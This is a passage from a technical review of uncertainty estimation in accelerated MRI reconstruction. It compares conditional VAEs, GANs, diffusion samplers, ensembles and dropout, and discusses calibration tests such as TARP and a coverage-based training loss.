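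Their comparison is narrower than that conclusion. They measured the networks' uncertainty as the disagreement within an ensemble (several separately trained copies of a network), which mainly reflects uncertainty about the network. They did not test a VAE or a diffusion model, which would have been closer comparisons because both can represent the uncertainty from missing data. The correlations also come from sampling k-space at random points in two dimensions, a scheme that Eldaly and colleagues say nobody uses in practice. A high correlation means the map is bright in the right places, but its values could still be several times too small. The method took 7 to 9.5 minutes per image on a laptop.

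### Samples in a single pass

*Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* introduced PHiRec, a conditional VAE that learns to go directly from an undersampled scan to plausible images, without a random walk. Its input is xᵤ, the crude image produced by setting the missing k-space samples to zero. Random numbers called latent variables determine which plausible reconstruction it produces.

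One such number is enough for the two-pixel scan. If z follows a standard normal distribution, and the decoder returns (8, 2) when z exceeds 0.84 and (5, 5) otherwise, 20% of the samples will show the lesion.

Real images need many more. PHiRec has five sets of latent variables, z₁ to z₅. The first has the full resolution of the image and each further set halves it, so for an image of 256 × 256 pixels the coarsest set would be 16 × 16. Sampling runs from coarse to fine:

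1. A network calculates a mean and a standard deviation for every element of z₅ from xᵤ, and the computer draws random values accordingly.
2. It does the same for z₄, now with both xᵤ and z₅ as input, and continues up to z₁.
3. A decoder turns all five sets into changes at the five resolutions and adds them to xᵤ.

This order lets the fine detail depend on the broad changes. Earlier conditional VAEs had only one coarse set of latent variables. They tended to produce blurry images and could describe uncertainty only at low resolution.

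Training has to work with one true image per scan, and nobody knows which latent values should have produced it. A second network, q, therefore estimates them with the reference image x as an extra input. The first network, p, has only xᵤ. Training adjusts both networks and the decoder to maximise

E_q[log p(x | z₁, …, z₅, xᵤ)] − Σₗ αₗ KL(qₗ ‖ pₗ)

which is a weighted form of the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the reference image. Because PHiRec assumes a normal distribution with a fixed variance, this amounts to a squared error. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the latent values that q proposes lie from those that p would propose. Without this penalty, q could smuggle the whole reference image into the latent variables, and the model would fail on a new patient, for whom there is no reference image. The weights αₗ = 4ˡ⁻¹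 rise from 1 for the finest level to 256 for the coarsest. Each coarser level has only a quarter as many elements, so it would otherwise count for too little.

After training, q is not needed. The team drew 20 samples per scan to calculate the mean and standard deviation. PHiRec's images were slightly blurry, probably because the squared error makes the decoder average over anything the latent variables do not determine. The model has no data-consistency step, so a sample need not match the recorded k-space. Because the model learns from pairs of undersampled and fully sampled images, a new sampling pattern may require retraining.

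A conditional GAN is another single-pass method. Its generator, the network that produces the image, receives random noise along with the scan, so one scan can give many different images. Tezcan and colleagues adapted one from CT and compared it with their random walk. At 5×, the GAN's samples were more than twice as far from the recorded k-space data as the random walk's, because the GAN's design had no data term. The GAN's samples differed from one another by 12%, which matched their error against the reference image. By the rough check above, the GAN's spread reflected its error better than the random walk's did, although the GAN was less accurate. However, GANs are known for mode collapse, in which the noise has little effect and the generator returns nearly the same image every time.

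Normalizing flows turn random noise into an image through a series of reversible steps, which lets researchers calculate each image's exact probability. Webber and Reader (2024), in *Diffusion models for medical image reconstruction*, judge that diffusion models produce better images than flows and VAEs do, and cover the range of possible images better than GANs do.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model trains on fully sampled images with random noise of many strengths added, and learns to recover the clean images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

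The link to the random walk is the score, ∇log p(x), which is the prior part of the Langevin step. Webber and Reader describe it as a vector that points from an image towards highly probable images. For an image xₜ that contains artificial noise with standard deviation σₜ, a result known as Tweedie's formula gives

∇log pₜ(xₜ) = (D(xₜ) − xₜ) / σₜ²

where D(xₜ) is the denoised image. A network that can remove noise can therefore also supply the score.

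D typically comes from training on squared error, so it returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. This is the same averaging that gave every patient a faint lesion. The reverse process escapes it by repeating the calculation as the noise gets weaker. Imagine an ideal denoiser for patients whose two pixels add up to 10, and give it the noisy image (7, 3):

| Standard deviation of the noise | Probability of a lesion | Denoised image |
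|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | (5.6, 4.4) |
| 1 | 83% | (7.5, 2.5) |
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | (8.0, 2.0) |

If the noise is strong, (7, 3) is hardly any evidence of a lesion, so the denoiser returns the average patient. If the noise is weak, only the lesion image could plausibly have produced (7, 3), so the denoiser returns that image. The process therefore moves from an average to a single image, and the random noise along the way determines which image it reaches.

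To reconstruct a scan, the sampler also needs the data. Bayes' rule again splits the gradient in two:

∇log pₜ(xₜ | y) = ∇log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇log pₜ(y | xₜ)

For a clean image and noise of unit variance, the data term is Aᴴ(y − Ax), the same correction that unrolled networks apply. But xₜ contains artificial noise, while y comes from the clean image. An exact data term would have to average over every clean image that could have produced xₜ, which would take too much computation.

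Luo, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian MRI reconstruction with joint uncertainty estimation using diffusion models*, included the forward model in every step of the reverse process. They took several Langevin steps at each noise level and started the next level from the last image. They averaged the samples to get the mean image. They also continued some sampling chains for 200 steps without adding noise, and these settled on a most probable image. At 8× acceleration, the reconstructions were almost free of aliasing but contained hallucinations, which the team could highlight by marking pixels with wide confidence intervals. They demonstrated this on example images, so we can't tell from them how many hallucinations such a map would miss.

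Blumenthal, Holliber and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for MR Image Reconstruction*, compared three ways of handling the data term:

- **Annealing** weakens the data term while the artificial noise is strong. In one brain scan, the sampler began by forming what looked like a different type of MRI image, with dark fluid, before the data term became strong enough to correct it.
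- **Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS)** applies the data term to the denoised image D(xₜ). It works poorly with the scanner's true noise level, so users adjust the weight of the data term by hand. The samples then no longer come from the true posterior.
- **The exact likelihood**, their own proposal, uses the ordinary data term at full strength throughout. The intermediate images then follow a different path from the usual one, but only the distribution at the end has to be correct.

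The exact likelihood used to be impractical because the data restrict some patterns in the image very tightly, so large steps overshoot, while small steps explore the null space too slowly. The solution was to multiply each step by (AᴴA + I/σₜ²)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This makes steps smaller along patterns the scanner measures well than along those it does not measure. For a pattern measured with strength s, the factor is 1/(s² + 1/σₜ²). At σₜ = 10, it is about 0.01 for a pattern with s² = 100 and 100 for a pattern in the null space.

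On brain scans from one healthy volunteer, this sampler was faster than annealing and DPS and scored higher on PSNR and SSIM at 4× and 12×. The same settings worked for a radial scan, which records k-space along spokes instead of parallel lines. DPS performed comparably there only when tuned separately for each number of spokes. A single healthy volunteer is enough to show that the calculation works, but provides little evidence of how the sampler behaves with disease.

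### Disagreement about recorded data

*On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024) distinguishes two ways of using the measurements in a diffusion model. The first adds an approximate gradient that pulls the image towards the data. The second enforces data consistency directly, for example by overwriting the relevant part of k-space with the recorded values. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Measured-Subspace Consistency*, call the resulting samplers soft and consistent, respectively.

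Every sample for a patient comes from the same scan, so without measurement noise all of them should have the same values at the recorded k-space positions and differ only in the null space. Lee and Choi found that samples from soft methods also differ at the recorded positions, which they call measured-subspace leakage. This leakage makes the uncertainty map brighter by adding variation in values that the scanner has already measured.

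To measure the leakage, they convert each finished sample back into k-space for every coil and calculate the standard deviation across samples at each position. Averaging over the recorded positions gives the measured-subspace dispersion (MSD), and averaging over the skipped positions gives the unmeasured-subspace dispersion (USD). Neither calculation needs a reference image, so a hospital could in principle run them on a patient's own scan. A good sampler should have a low MSD, but a low MSD alone doesn't show that a sampler is good, because a model that returns the same image every time has an MSD of zero.

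The correction is simple. In its ideal form, it changes a sample z to

z + A⁺(y − Az)

where A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, turns the mismatch in k-space into the smallest image change that removes it. Suppose two samples for the two-pixel scan are (5.3, 4.9) and (8.2, 2.2). They add up to 10.2 and 10.4, although the scanner recorded 10. The correction takes 0.1 from each pixel of the first and 0.2 from each pixel of the second, which leaves (5.2, 4.8) and (8.0, 2.0). Both now fit the data, and the difference between them lies entirely in the null space.

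Calculating A⁺ for several coils is slow and can be unstable. The practical version converts the sample into k-space for each coil, replaces the values at the recorded positions with the scanner's measurements, and recombines the coils into an image. Recombining the coils mixes some of the remaining variation back into the recorded positions, so the MSD falls substantially but does not reach zero.

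Lee and Choi tested the correction on six diffusion samplers. The table gives their results for knee scans at 8× acceleration, using a model trained only on brain scans. MSD values are in units of 10⁻⁴ and can be compared before and after correction, but less reliably between samplers.

| Sampler | Type | MSD before | MSD after | Reduction | PSNR before | PSNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
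| DPS | soft | 40.2 | 5.1 | 7.9-fold | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Nila-DC | soft | 24.3 | 7.0 | 3.5-fold | 27.4 | 27.5 |
| ΠGDM | soft | 51.7 | 9.3 | 5.6-fold | 22.0 | 23.3 |
| DDNM | consistent | 6.3 | 5.0 | 1.3-fold | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| MCG | consistent | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.1-fold | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Score-MRI | consistent | 5.1 | 4.4 | 1.2-fold | 27.2 | 27.2 |

In the reverse test, with a knee model and five types of brain image, the correction reduced the MSD of DPS by a median factor of 16.5, and by about 29 for one type. It also preserved the diversity in the null space, and on knees DPS kept 99.3% of its original USD. For comparison, the team enforced consistency with the data without randomness in the sampling, which reduced the MSD almost to zero but kept only 7.5% of the USD.

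PSNR hardly changed for any sampler except ΠGDM, the weakest. When a separate program outlined the brain on DPS images, its Dice score changed by at most 0.001. So the correction mainly improves the uncertainty map. It cannot make the null-space content more accurate, and nobody has yet tested whether the cleaner map helps a radiologist.

Because measurements contain noise, samples from a correct posterior can differ somewhat at the measured values. If a recorded value could be off by 2%, the samples may differ there by about that much. The correction removes this legitimate variation too, and gives every sample the same noisy measurement. The MSD does not subtract the spread that noise would justify, so a value above zero does not necessarily indicate a fault. A sampler with the exact likelihood should in theory produce the right amount of variation, provided that it runs long enough and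 the noise level is correct. Lee and Choi did not test this method.

### Speed, sharpness and sampling patterns

Diffusion samplers are slow because each sample requires many passes through the network. Blumenthal and colleagues used 240 passes per sample in their standard setting. Each pass took about 4.5 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Including the data term, each sample took roughly 1.4 seconds, after about three seconds of start-up. At that rate, 20 samples for each of 30 slices would take 14 minutes on one card, much longer than many scans. At 4×, starting from weaker noise cut the number of passes to 80. The correction for leakage adds almost no time. In Lee and Choi's test, it took 1.09 milliseconds for a batch of eight samples, compared with 73 milliseconds for each of the sampler's 300 denoising steps.

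Another way to save time is to make the networks smaller. *Cascaded Posterior Sampling with Diffusion Priors for Highly Accelerated MRI* (Chand, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two diffusion models. The first reconstructs a coarse image of 96 × 96 pixels from the centre of k-space, which most scans sample densely. The second adds the detail at 384 × 384 pixels, guided by the coarse image and all the recorded data. Each network has about 6.7 million parameters, compared with 65.5 million for the single network used by the competing samplers.

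The test covered ten brain slices, with five samples averaged for each. In the table, 1D means the scan skips whole lines, and 2D means it skips points in both directions. ALPS and DAPS are other recent diffusion samplers.

| Sampling | Cascade | ALPS | DAPS | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, 10× | 38.6 dB | 38.6 dB | 29.4 dB | 19.6 dB |
| 2D, 15× | 32.5 dB | 26.5 dB | 25.0 dB | 17.6 dB |
| 1D, 15× | 28.1 dB | 23.1 dB | 23.9 dB | 18.2 dB |

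The cascade only catches up at 10× and performs better at 15×, far beyond the roughly fourfold acceleration of current clinical scans. Ten slices is also a very small sample. Chand and colleagues presented uncertainty maps but did not test their calibration, and the maps may be poorly calibrated. In their example, the uncertainty at 15× was about ten times lower for 2D sampling than for 1D sampling, but the PSNR values imply that the typical error was only about 1.7 times lower. The maps come from one example and the PSNR from all ten slices, so the mismatch is not proof, but it is unlikely that both maps are right.

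DPS did far worse here than in Lee and Choi's study, where it reached 36.5 dB on knees at 8× with 2D sampling. The anatomy, the networks and the acceleration all differed. But both teams kept the recommended settings, and Blumenthal and colleagues found that the best weight for the data term in DPS depends on the acceleration and the noise. Because default settings can work in one experiment and fail in another, a ranking of samplers may partly reflect how well their settings fit the experiment.

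The main differences between the families are these:

| Method | Cost | Sharpness | Diversity | New sampling pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with a VAE prior | about 2 hours for 10,000 related samples | blurry before k-space data are added | too low in the 5× test | same model |
| Conditional VAE | one pass per sample | slightly blurry | generally good | may need retraining |
| Conditional GAN | one pass per sample | good | prone to mode collapse | usually needs retraining |
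| Diffusion model as prior | 80 to 300 passes per sample in the tests above | good | generally good | same model |

The last column follows from what each model learns. A conditional VAE or GAN learns from pairs of undersampled and full images, so its training depends on the sampling pattern, whereas a prior learns from full images alone and the pattern enters only later, through A. This gives the prior an advantage in hospitals, where protocols vary between scanners and body parts.

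The sampling pattern still affects the result when the model stays the same. With one knee model at 8× acceleration, DPS scored 30.9 dB for evenly spaced lines and 36.5 dB for points scattered in two dimensions. The training images also matter. With the model trained only on brains, DPS scored 28.3 dB on knees at 8×, lower than with the knee model for any pattern at that acceleration.

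## Uncertainty about the network itself

Another group of methods varies the network while keeping the scan data fixed, whereas posterior samplers vary the image using one trained network. A network has millions of adjustable weights but is trained on a limited number of scans, so many different settings of the weights fit those scans about equally well. Networks with different settings can still produce different results for a new patient, and these differences are a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

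In Bayesian terms, the weights θ have a posterior distribution given the training set D, and the ideal prediction averages over all of them:

p(x | y, D) = ∫ p(x | y, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can calculate this integral for a real network, so researchers obtain a few sets of weights, reconstruct the scan with each, and calculate the mean and standard deviation at every pixel.

### Four ways to vary the weights

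Monte Carlo dropout takes the least computation of the ways to estimate uncertainty about the network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, and developers normally disable it after training. In the Monte Carlo version, as *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) explains, they leave it on, so each pass through the network gives a slightly different image. The size of the differences depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. In *NPB-REC*, Khawaled and Freiman (2024) had to set the rate to 0.001 for an unrolled network because higher rates made training unstable.

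A deep ensemble consists of several networks with the same design, each trained from different random starting weights. Hepp, Gatidis and colleagues say this works with any learned reconstruction method. It takes a lot of computation, because producing 20 different images requires training 20 networks.

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation of Learned Variational MRI Reconstruction*, Narnhofer, Effland and colleagues (2021) trained a single network whose weights follow a normal distribution with a learned mean and covariance Σ. For each scan they drew 32 sets of weights, at three seconds per reconstruction. Training for accuracy alone would shrink the distribution to a single point, because varying the weights makes reconstructions worse on average. To prevent this, they added the penalty β(α tr Σ − log det Σ).

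A single weight with variance s² shows what this does. Suppose that varying the weight raises the training error by cs². Training then minimises

cs² + β(αs² − log s²)

and the minimum is at s² = β/(c + αβ). If αβ is small compared with c, doubling β almost doubles the variance of the weight. The brightness of the uncertainty map therefore depends partly on numbers that the developer picked. PSNR is no help in picking them, since Narnhofer and colleagues found that it fell steadily, though only slightly, as they allowed more variation. Judged by PSNR alone, the best amount of uncertainty would be none.

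Khawaled and Freiman applied Langevin sampling, the random walk described earlier for images, to the network's weights by adding random noise to every training step. Once the training error levels off, the noise keeps the network moving among good settings, and each saved copy counts as a sample. They trained for 40 passes through the data and kept the last nine copies. At 8× acceleration with evenly spaced lines, the average of the nine images had a PSNR of 34.6 decibels, compared with 33.1 for an ordinary network of the same design. They chose to keep nine copies based on image quality on 32 test images, which did not ensure that the spread among the nine images was the right size.

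| Method | What varies | Training | Cost per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are active | one network | one pass per image |
| Deep ensemble | all weights, from different starting points | one network per image | one pass per image |
| Gaussian weights | weights drawn from a learned distribution | one network, 14 days instead of 10 | one pass per image |
| Langevin sampling | weights saved late in training | one network | one pass per saved copy |

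### Why agreement proves little

Suppose five networks are trained to reconstruct the two-pixel scan from the same large group of patients, 20% of whom had the lesion. If they are trained on squared error, all five return about (5.6, 4.4) for a sum of 10. The spread between their outputs is close to zero, but the true standard deviation of each pixel is 1.2. If they are trained on absolute error, all five return (5, 5) and miss every lesion. The outputs agree because the networks learned from the same patients, even though a sum of 10 can come from a patient with or without the lesion.

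This can be written as a sum. Let f̄ be the average output of the ensemble and m the posterior mean. Then

average squared error of a member = posterior variance + ‖m − f̄‖² + spread among members

An observer without a reference image can measure only the last term. In the earlier example of training at a hospital where the lesion is more common, all members would return (6.5, 3.5), so the three terms would be 2.88, 1.62 and 0. More training data from that hospital would make the members agree more closely without reducing either of the other terms.

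The same applies to networks with a data-consistency step. In Narnhofer and colleagues' method, this step follows each network update, so large differences between the 32 images appear only in the parts of k-space that the scanner did not sample. The differences should appear there, but their size still reflects how much the networks' estimates of the missing data vary, and the networks may all make the same error.

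Experiments on real anatomy gave similar results. *Evaluating structural uncertainty in accelerated MRI* (2025) segmented the images from ensembles of reconstruction networks and found both variability and bias in the anatomical structures. The spread in voxel brightness poorly predicted the variability in shape, and a bias that all members share does not appear in the spread. In Eldaly and colleagues' tests, ensemble uncertainty maps matched the actual error less closely as the scan recorded more data. For an unrolled network called MoDL, the correlation fell from 0.40 with 5% of k-space to 0.20 with 40%.

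### A variance output for the missing data

A deterministic network can learn to estimate the typical size of its own error. It needs a second output, a variance σ² for each pixel, next to the usual pixel value μ. Training minimises

(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term penalizes errors more heavily where the predicted variance is small, and the second penalizes large variance everywhere. This is heteroscedastic regression, meaning the variance may differ from pixel to pixel. For a given scan, the loss is smallest when μ is the posterior mean and σ² is the average squared error around it. For the first pixel of the two-pixel scan, that gives μ = 5.6 and σ² = 1.44, so the second output recovers the missing standard deviation of 1.2.

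Schlemper, Castro and colleagues, in *Bayesian deep learning for accelerated mr image reconstruction*, combined this output with Monte Carlo dropout. With several networks or passes, the two kinds of variance add up:

total variance = average of the σ² values + variance of the μ values

If five networks predict values of μ between 5.5 and 5.7 and all predict a σ² of 1.44, the variance of μ across the networks is less than 0.01. Nearly all the uncertainty then comes from the missing data, and collecting more training scans would hardly reduce it.

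However, the variance output describes each pixel separately. Drawing each pixel at random from its own distribution could give (6.8, 5.6), whose total of 12.4 matches no patient, so this method cannot produce plausible alternative images. The accuracy of the variance also depends on the training. A network that has partly memorised its training scans makes small errors on them, so it learns to predict variances that are too small for new patients. On an unfamiliar kind of scan, both the image and its predicted variance are extrapolations.

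### The 2023 knee comparison and a later test

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Propagation in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Fischer, Küstner and Baumgartner carried out what they believed was the first thorough numerical comparison of these methods for MRI. They used raw knee scans from several coils and tested six approaches:

- Monte Carlo dropout
- a variance output
- dropout and a variance output together
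- an ensemble of 20 networks
- the probabilistic U-Net, a conditional VAE originally designed for segmentation
- PHiRec, their own conditional VAE

Each produced 20 images per scan at 4×, 8× and 16× acceleration. The networks had trained on all three acceleration factors in one setting and only on 4× in the other, where the 8× and 16× scans were therefore unfamiliar.

Image quality was similar across the methods and fell with acceleration. The estimated uncertainty should have risen, because an 8× scan contains half as much data as a 4× scan, but for most methods it fell between 4× and 8×. Only PHiRec's rose consistently. Someone who used the total spread to decide whether a scan was too fast would often have preferred 8× to 4×. The uncertainty may have fallen because networks produce smoother images from less data, and smooth images differ less from one another.

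PHiRec's uncertainty maps also correlated most strongly with the squared error in both settings. Dropout with a variance output came second, and the probabilistic U-Net came last because its samples were too similar.

The comparison favoured methods that represent missing data. When the networks had trained on every acceleration factor, most of the uncertainty was aleatoric, which dropout and ensembles are not designed to measure. Testing on a new acceleration factor should have suited dropout and ensembles better, but PHiRec still performed best. The researchers suspect that this change was too small to add much epistemic uncertainty, and they did not test a change of anatomy. All the networks were plain U-Nets or close relatives without data consistency, so the results may not carry over to the unrolled networks that scanner makers use. The researchers also judged calibration by correlation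 with error, which does not test whether the uncertainty values are the right size.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *QUTCC*, dealt with the last problem by using held-out cases to rescale every method's intervals until they covered about 90% of pixels. They then compared the widths, because narrower intervals are more informative when coverage is equal. The table gives their results for accelerated MRI, with pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own method, QUTCC, is a single network that learns the limits of the interval directly.

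| Pixel brightness | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | QUTCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 0.132 | 0.088 | 0.092 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.304 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.680 | 0.140 | 0.136 |

Dropout's intervals had to be almost five times as wide as the other methods' in the brightest areas, so its spread was a poor guide to where the errors were. The ensemble did about as well as QUTCC but needed roughly ten times as much training. This is a better result for ensembles than the 2023 study suggests, but the test was not very demanding, because the ensemble's and QUTCC's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere above a brightness of 0.2. If the errors are that uniform, a method gains little from locating them precisely.

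### Unfamiliar anatomy, scanners and disease

Varying the network should be most useful for scans unlike the training data, because training does not constrain the networks to produce similar outputs there. Khawaled and Freiman tested this by applying a network trained on brain scans to knee scans, and one trained on knee scans to brain scans. The spread of their Langevin samples was significantly higher when the body part or the sampling pattern differed from the training data. The spread from dropout did not differ significantly for the shift from knee to brain. These are differences between groups of scans whose spreads can overlap, so a significant difference does not guarantee that the spread would identify a single unsuitable scan.

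Giannakopoulos and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an uncertainty map, which also changed with the sampling pattern. When the share of fully sampled central lines differed from the 5.3% used in training, both the reconstruction error and the predicted uncertainty increased.

Other detectors examine the scan data directly. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) calculates how badly a diffusion model's prior fits a single undersampled scan. With a brain-trained model, the test separated 50 brain scans from 50 knee scans very well at 4× and 8× undersampling. Its alarm threshold was the 95th percentile of another 50 brain scans, so about one brain scan in 20 should trigger a false alarm. *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (2025) also uses only undersampled k-space, at 4×,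 6× and 8×, but measures how much whole collections of brain, knee and prostate scans differ. Both results show that undersampled data can reveal a mismatch, but detecting a change of body part has little practical value because hospitals already record which part they scanned.

A change of scanner is more realistic. Shor and Bronstein (2026), in *MRI Reconstruction Risk Estimation from Inference Dynamics*, moved three unrolled networks from the fastMRI brain scans to M4Raw, a set of scans from a scanner with a much weaker magnet. The median normalised squared error of one of them, VarNet, rose from 0.006 to 2.42. This measure divides the squared error by the squared brightness of the true image, so a completely black image would score 1.

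Shor and Bronstein wanted to predict the error of each reconstruction without a reference image. Their score uses the intermediate images inside the unrolled network, including how much each step changes the image and whether successive steps change it in the same direction. They compared this score with a second network that predicts the error from the finished image, and with the width of calibrated intervals. The table gives the correlation between each score and the logarithm of the true error, first on familiar scans and then on the low-field scans.

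| Score | XPDNet | VarNet | PromptMR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of intermediate images | 0.80 → 0.63 | 0.85 → −0.94 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Error-prediction network | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.76 → −0.75 | 0.62 → 0.65 |
| Interval width | 0.79 → 0.30 | 0.82 → 0.68 | 0.86 → 0.42 |

A score with a correlation of −0.94 is worse than no score, because it ranks the worst reconstructions as the safest. The cause is unclear. Refitting the score with reference images from only four low-field patients changed the correlation to +0.94 for other patients, so the original score was informative but had the wrong sign. To discover this, a hospital would have needed some fully sampled scans from its own machine in addition to the scores.

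A much simpler check, measuring the mismatch between the reconstruction and the recorded k-space data, detected VarNet's failure. On the low-field scans, this mismatch had a correlation of 0.97 with the error. It had been nearly useless on familiar scans (0.21) and remained so for PromptMR+ on the low-field scans (0.15). Shor and Bronstein did not test dropout or ensembles, so it is unknown whether those would have detected the failure.

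Unfamiliar disease is the hardest case. A rare lesion affects a small part of an otherwise ordinary brain, so a score for the whole scan may barely change. Ye and colleagues list rare findings among the cases where their method could wrongly assign a low uncertainty. If a lesion lies entirely in the null space, no detector can find it from the scan data, because any score calculated from those data is the same with and without the lesion.

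## Testing and correcting stated uncertainty

Posterior samples, ensembles and variance outputs all give an uncertainty estimate for each pixel, and researchers usually judge these estimates by how well they correlate with the reconstruction error. Checking whether the estimates are the right size requires a separate test.

### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose the typical errors in four pixels are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model states uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation is exactly 1, although every stated value is ten times too small. Multiplying an uncertainty map s by any positive number c leaves its correlation with the error map e unchanged:

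corr(cs, e) = corr(s, e)

Coverage depends on the width of the interval. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an interval that extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side of the estimate contains the true value 90% of the time, and one a tenth as wide contains it 13% of the time.

A model's 90% intervals can be well calibrated even if its 50% intervals are not, so researchers check many levels at once. They plot a coverage curve of the share of cases in which the interval contained the true value against the stated probability. The curve follows the diagonal if the model is calibrated and, for two-sided intervals, falls below it if the model is overconfident.

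A posterior sampler produces whole images, so testing it requires regions in the space of all images instead of intervals. The usual choice is the highest-density region, the smallest region that holds a given share of the model's probability, such as 90%. Finding it requires the probability density of each image, which GANs and diffusion models do not readily provide. *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that needs only samples.

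### Comparing samples with the truth

The test is called TARP, short for "tests of accuracy with random points". It works on a set of scans for which the true image is known:

1. Pick any image as an anchor. (Lemos and colleagues call it a reference point, but it has nothing to do with the reference image.)
2. Measure the distance from the anchor to the true image, for example as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.
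3. Draw samples from the model and calculate what share of them lie closer to the anchor than the true image does. If 5 of 20 samples are closer, the share is 25%.
4. Repeat this for the other scans, and plot how often the share falls below 10%, 20% and so on.

If the samples come from the true posterior, the true image is one more draw from the same distribution. It is equally likely to have any rank when the images are ordered by distance, so the shares spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the curve follows the diagonal.

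An overconfident model's samples are too similar and form a tight cluster. Usually the whole cluster is either closer to the anchor than the true image is or further away, so the share of samples that are closer is usually near 0% or 100%. The model's curve therefore runs above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high ones, unlike the curve for ordinary intervals. If the samples vary too much, the shares are concentrated around 50%.

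Lemos and colleagues tried the test on artificial problems with up to 1,000 dimensions, where it detected a bias they had designed so that checks based on highest-density regions would miss it. They also applied it to two diffusion samplers that reconstruct small galaxy images from distorted ones. The sampler using exact formulas passed, but the one using the common approximations failed.

A model can pass the test without using the scan at all. Suppose it ignores the k-space data and returns images of random brains from the patient population. If the anchor is the same for every patient, the true image is just another random draw from that population, so the shares spread evenly and the model passes, like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning. Lemos and colleagues confirmed this with a simple one-dimensional example, in which such a model passed until they made the anchors depend on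 the data.

In MRI, comparing the samples with the recorded k-space data would expose a model this crude, but not one that keeps the recorded lines and fills in the skipped ones at random from the population. That model would also pass TARP, for the same reason, if the sampling pattern and anchor were fixed and distances were measured only in the null space.

Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, point out that errors can also cancel across scans. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of scan, A and B, and a region that should contain the true image half of the time. With one choice of anchors, the region contains the true image for 70% of A scans and 30% of B scans. The average is 50%, so the model appears calibrated. With another choice, the figures are 60% and 40%, which also average 50%. But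 using the first anchors for A and the second for B gives an average of (70% + 40%) / 2 = 55%, which reveals the error.

The main theorem is that only the true posterior passes every version of the test, provided the anchors can lie anywhere and the test can switch between them along any flat division of the measurement space. The proof assumes smooth probability densities and unlimited data, so a finite test can still miss errors.

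### Training on coverage

Remy and colleagues turned the test into a training objective. For each way of choosing anchors, they calculate

∫₀¹ (F(α) − α)² dα

where F(α) is the share of scans whose true image falls inside the region with stated probability α. The integral is zero when the coverage curve follows the diagonal. Averaging it over many choices of anchors, without first averaging the curves, prevents errors from cancelling. They call this loss TARP-CvM, after the Cramér–von Mises statistic on which it is based, and add it to the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. Counting how many samples are closer than the truth gives no gradient to train on, so they replace the count with a smooth approximation.

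They tested the loss on three imaging problems. For MRI they used knee images of 320 × 320 pixels from fastMRI, with a simulated single coil, no noise and 4× acceleration. The diffusion model had learned from 22,964 images and received the undersampled scan as an extra input. They then continued its training in four ways:

- with the ordinary loss only, as a control
- with the energy score, which penalises samples for being far from the truth and rewards them for being far from one another
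- with a version of that score for individual pixels
- with TARP-CvM

A model trained on TARP-CvM has an advantage in a TARP test, so the team also used Mira, a separate measure from *MIRA* (Sharief, Zeghal and colleagues, 2026). It uses a random region whose edge passes through one of the model's samples. If the region contains a share λ of the other samples, the score is about λ when the true image is inside and about 1 − λ when it is outside. For a calibrated model, the true image is inside with probability λ, so the expected score is λ² + (1 − λ)². Because λ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, this averages to 2/3. Overconfident models score lower, down to a minimum of 1/2, and underconfident models score higher.

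Sharief and colleagues note that a score of 2/3 is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. A model that ignores the scan also averages 2/3 if the regions are chosen without regard to the data.

Before the extra training, the diffusion models for all three problems scored between 0.51 and 0.61, so they were strongly overconfident. More training with the ordinary loss did not fix this. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found a similar problem outside medicine. On tasks such as reconstructing underground flow, models could fit the measurements or give good single estimates and still misrepresent the posterior. The benchmark could compare each model with a reference posterior, which nobody has for a real patient's scan.

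The table gives the MRI results. The gap is the difference between the two PSNR columns.

| Extra training | PSNR of mean image | PSNR of one sample | Gap | Spread of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss (control) | 37.47 dB | 35.41 dB | 2.06 dB | 0.028 |
| Energy score | 37.79 dB | 34.71 dB | 3.08 dB | 0.032 |
| Pixelwise score | 37.75 dB | 34.93 dB | 2.82 dB | 0.033 |
| TARP-CvM | 36.68 dB | 33.49 dB | 3.19 dB | 0.044 |

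Different methods did best on the two calibration measures. The energy score had the smallest coverage error, measured as the area between the TARP curve and the diagonal, but its Mira score still indicated overconfidence. TARP-CvM was the only method whose Mira score fell within the range expected by chance for a calibrated model. Its spread was 58% wider than the control's, and the PSNR of its mean image was 0.8 dB lower, which means about 20% more squared error.

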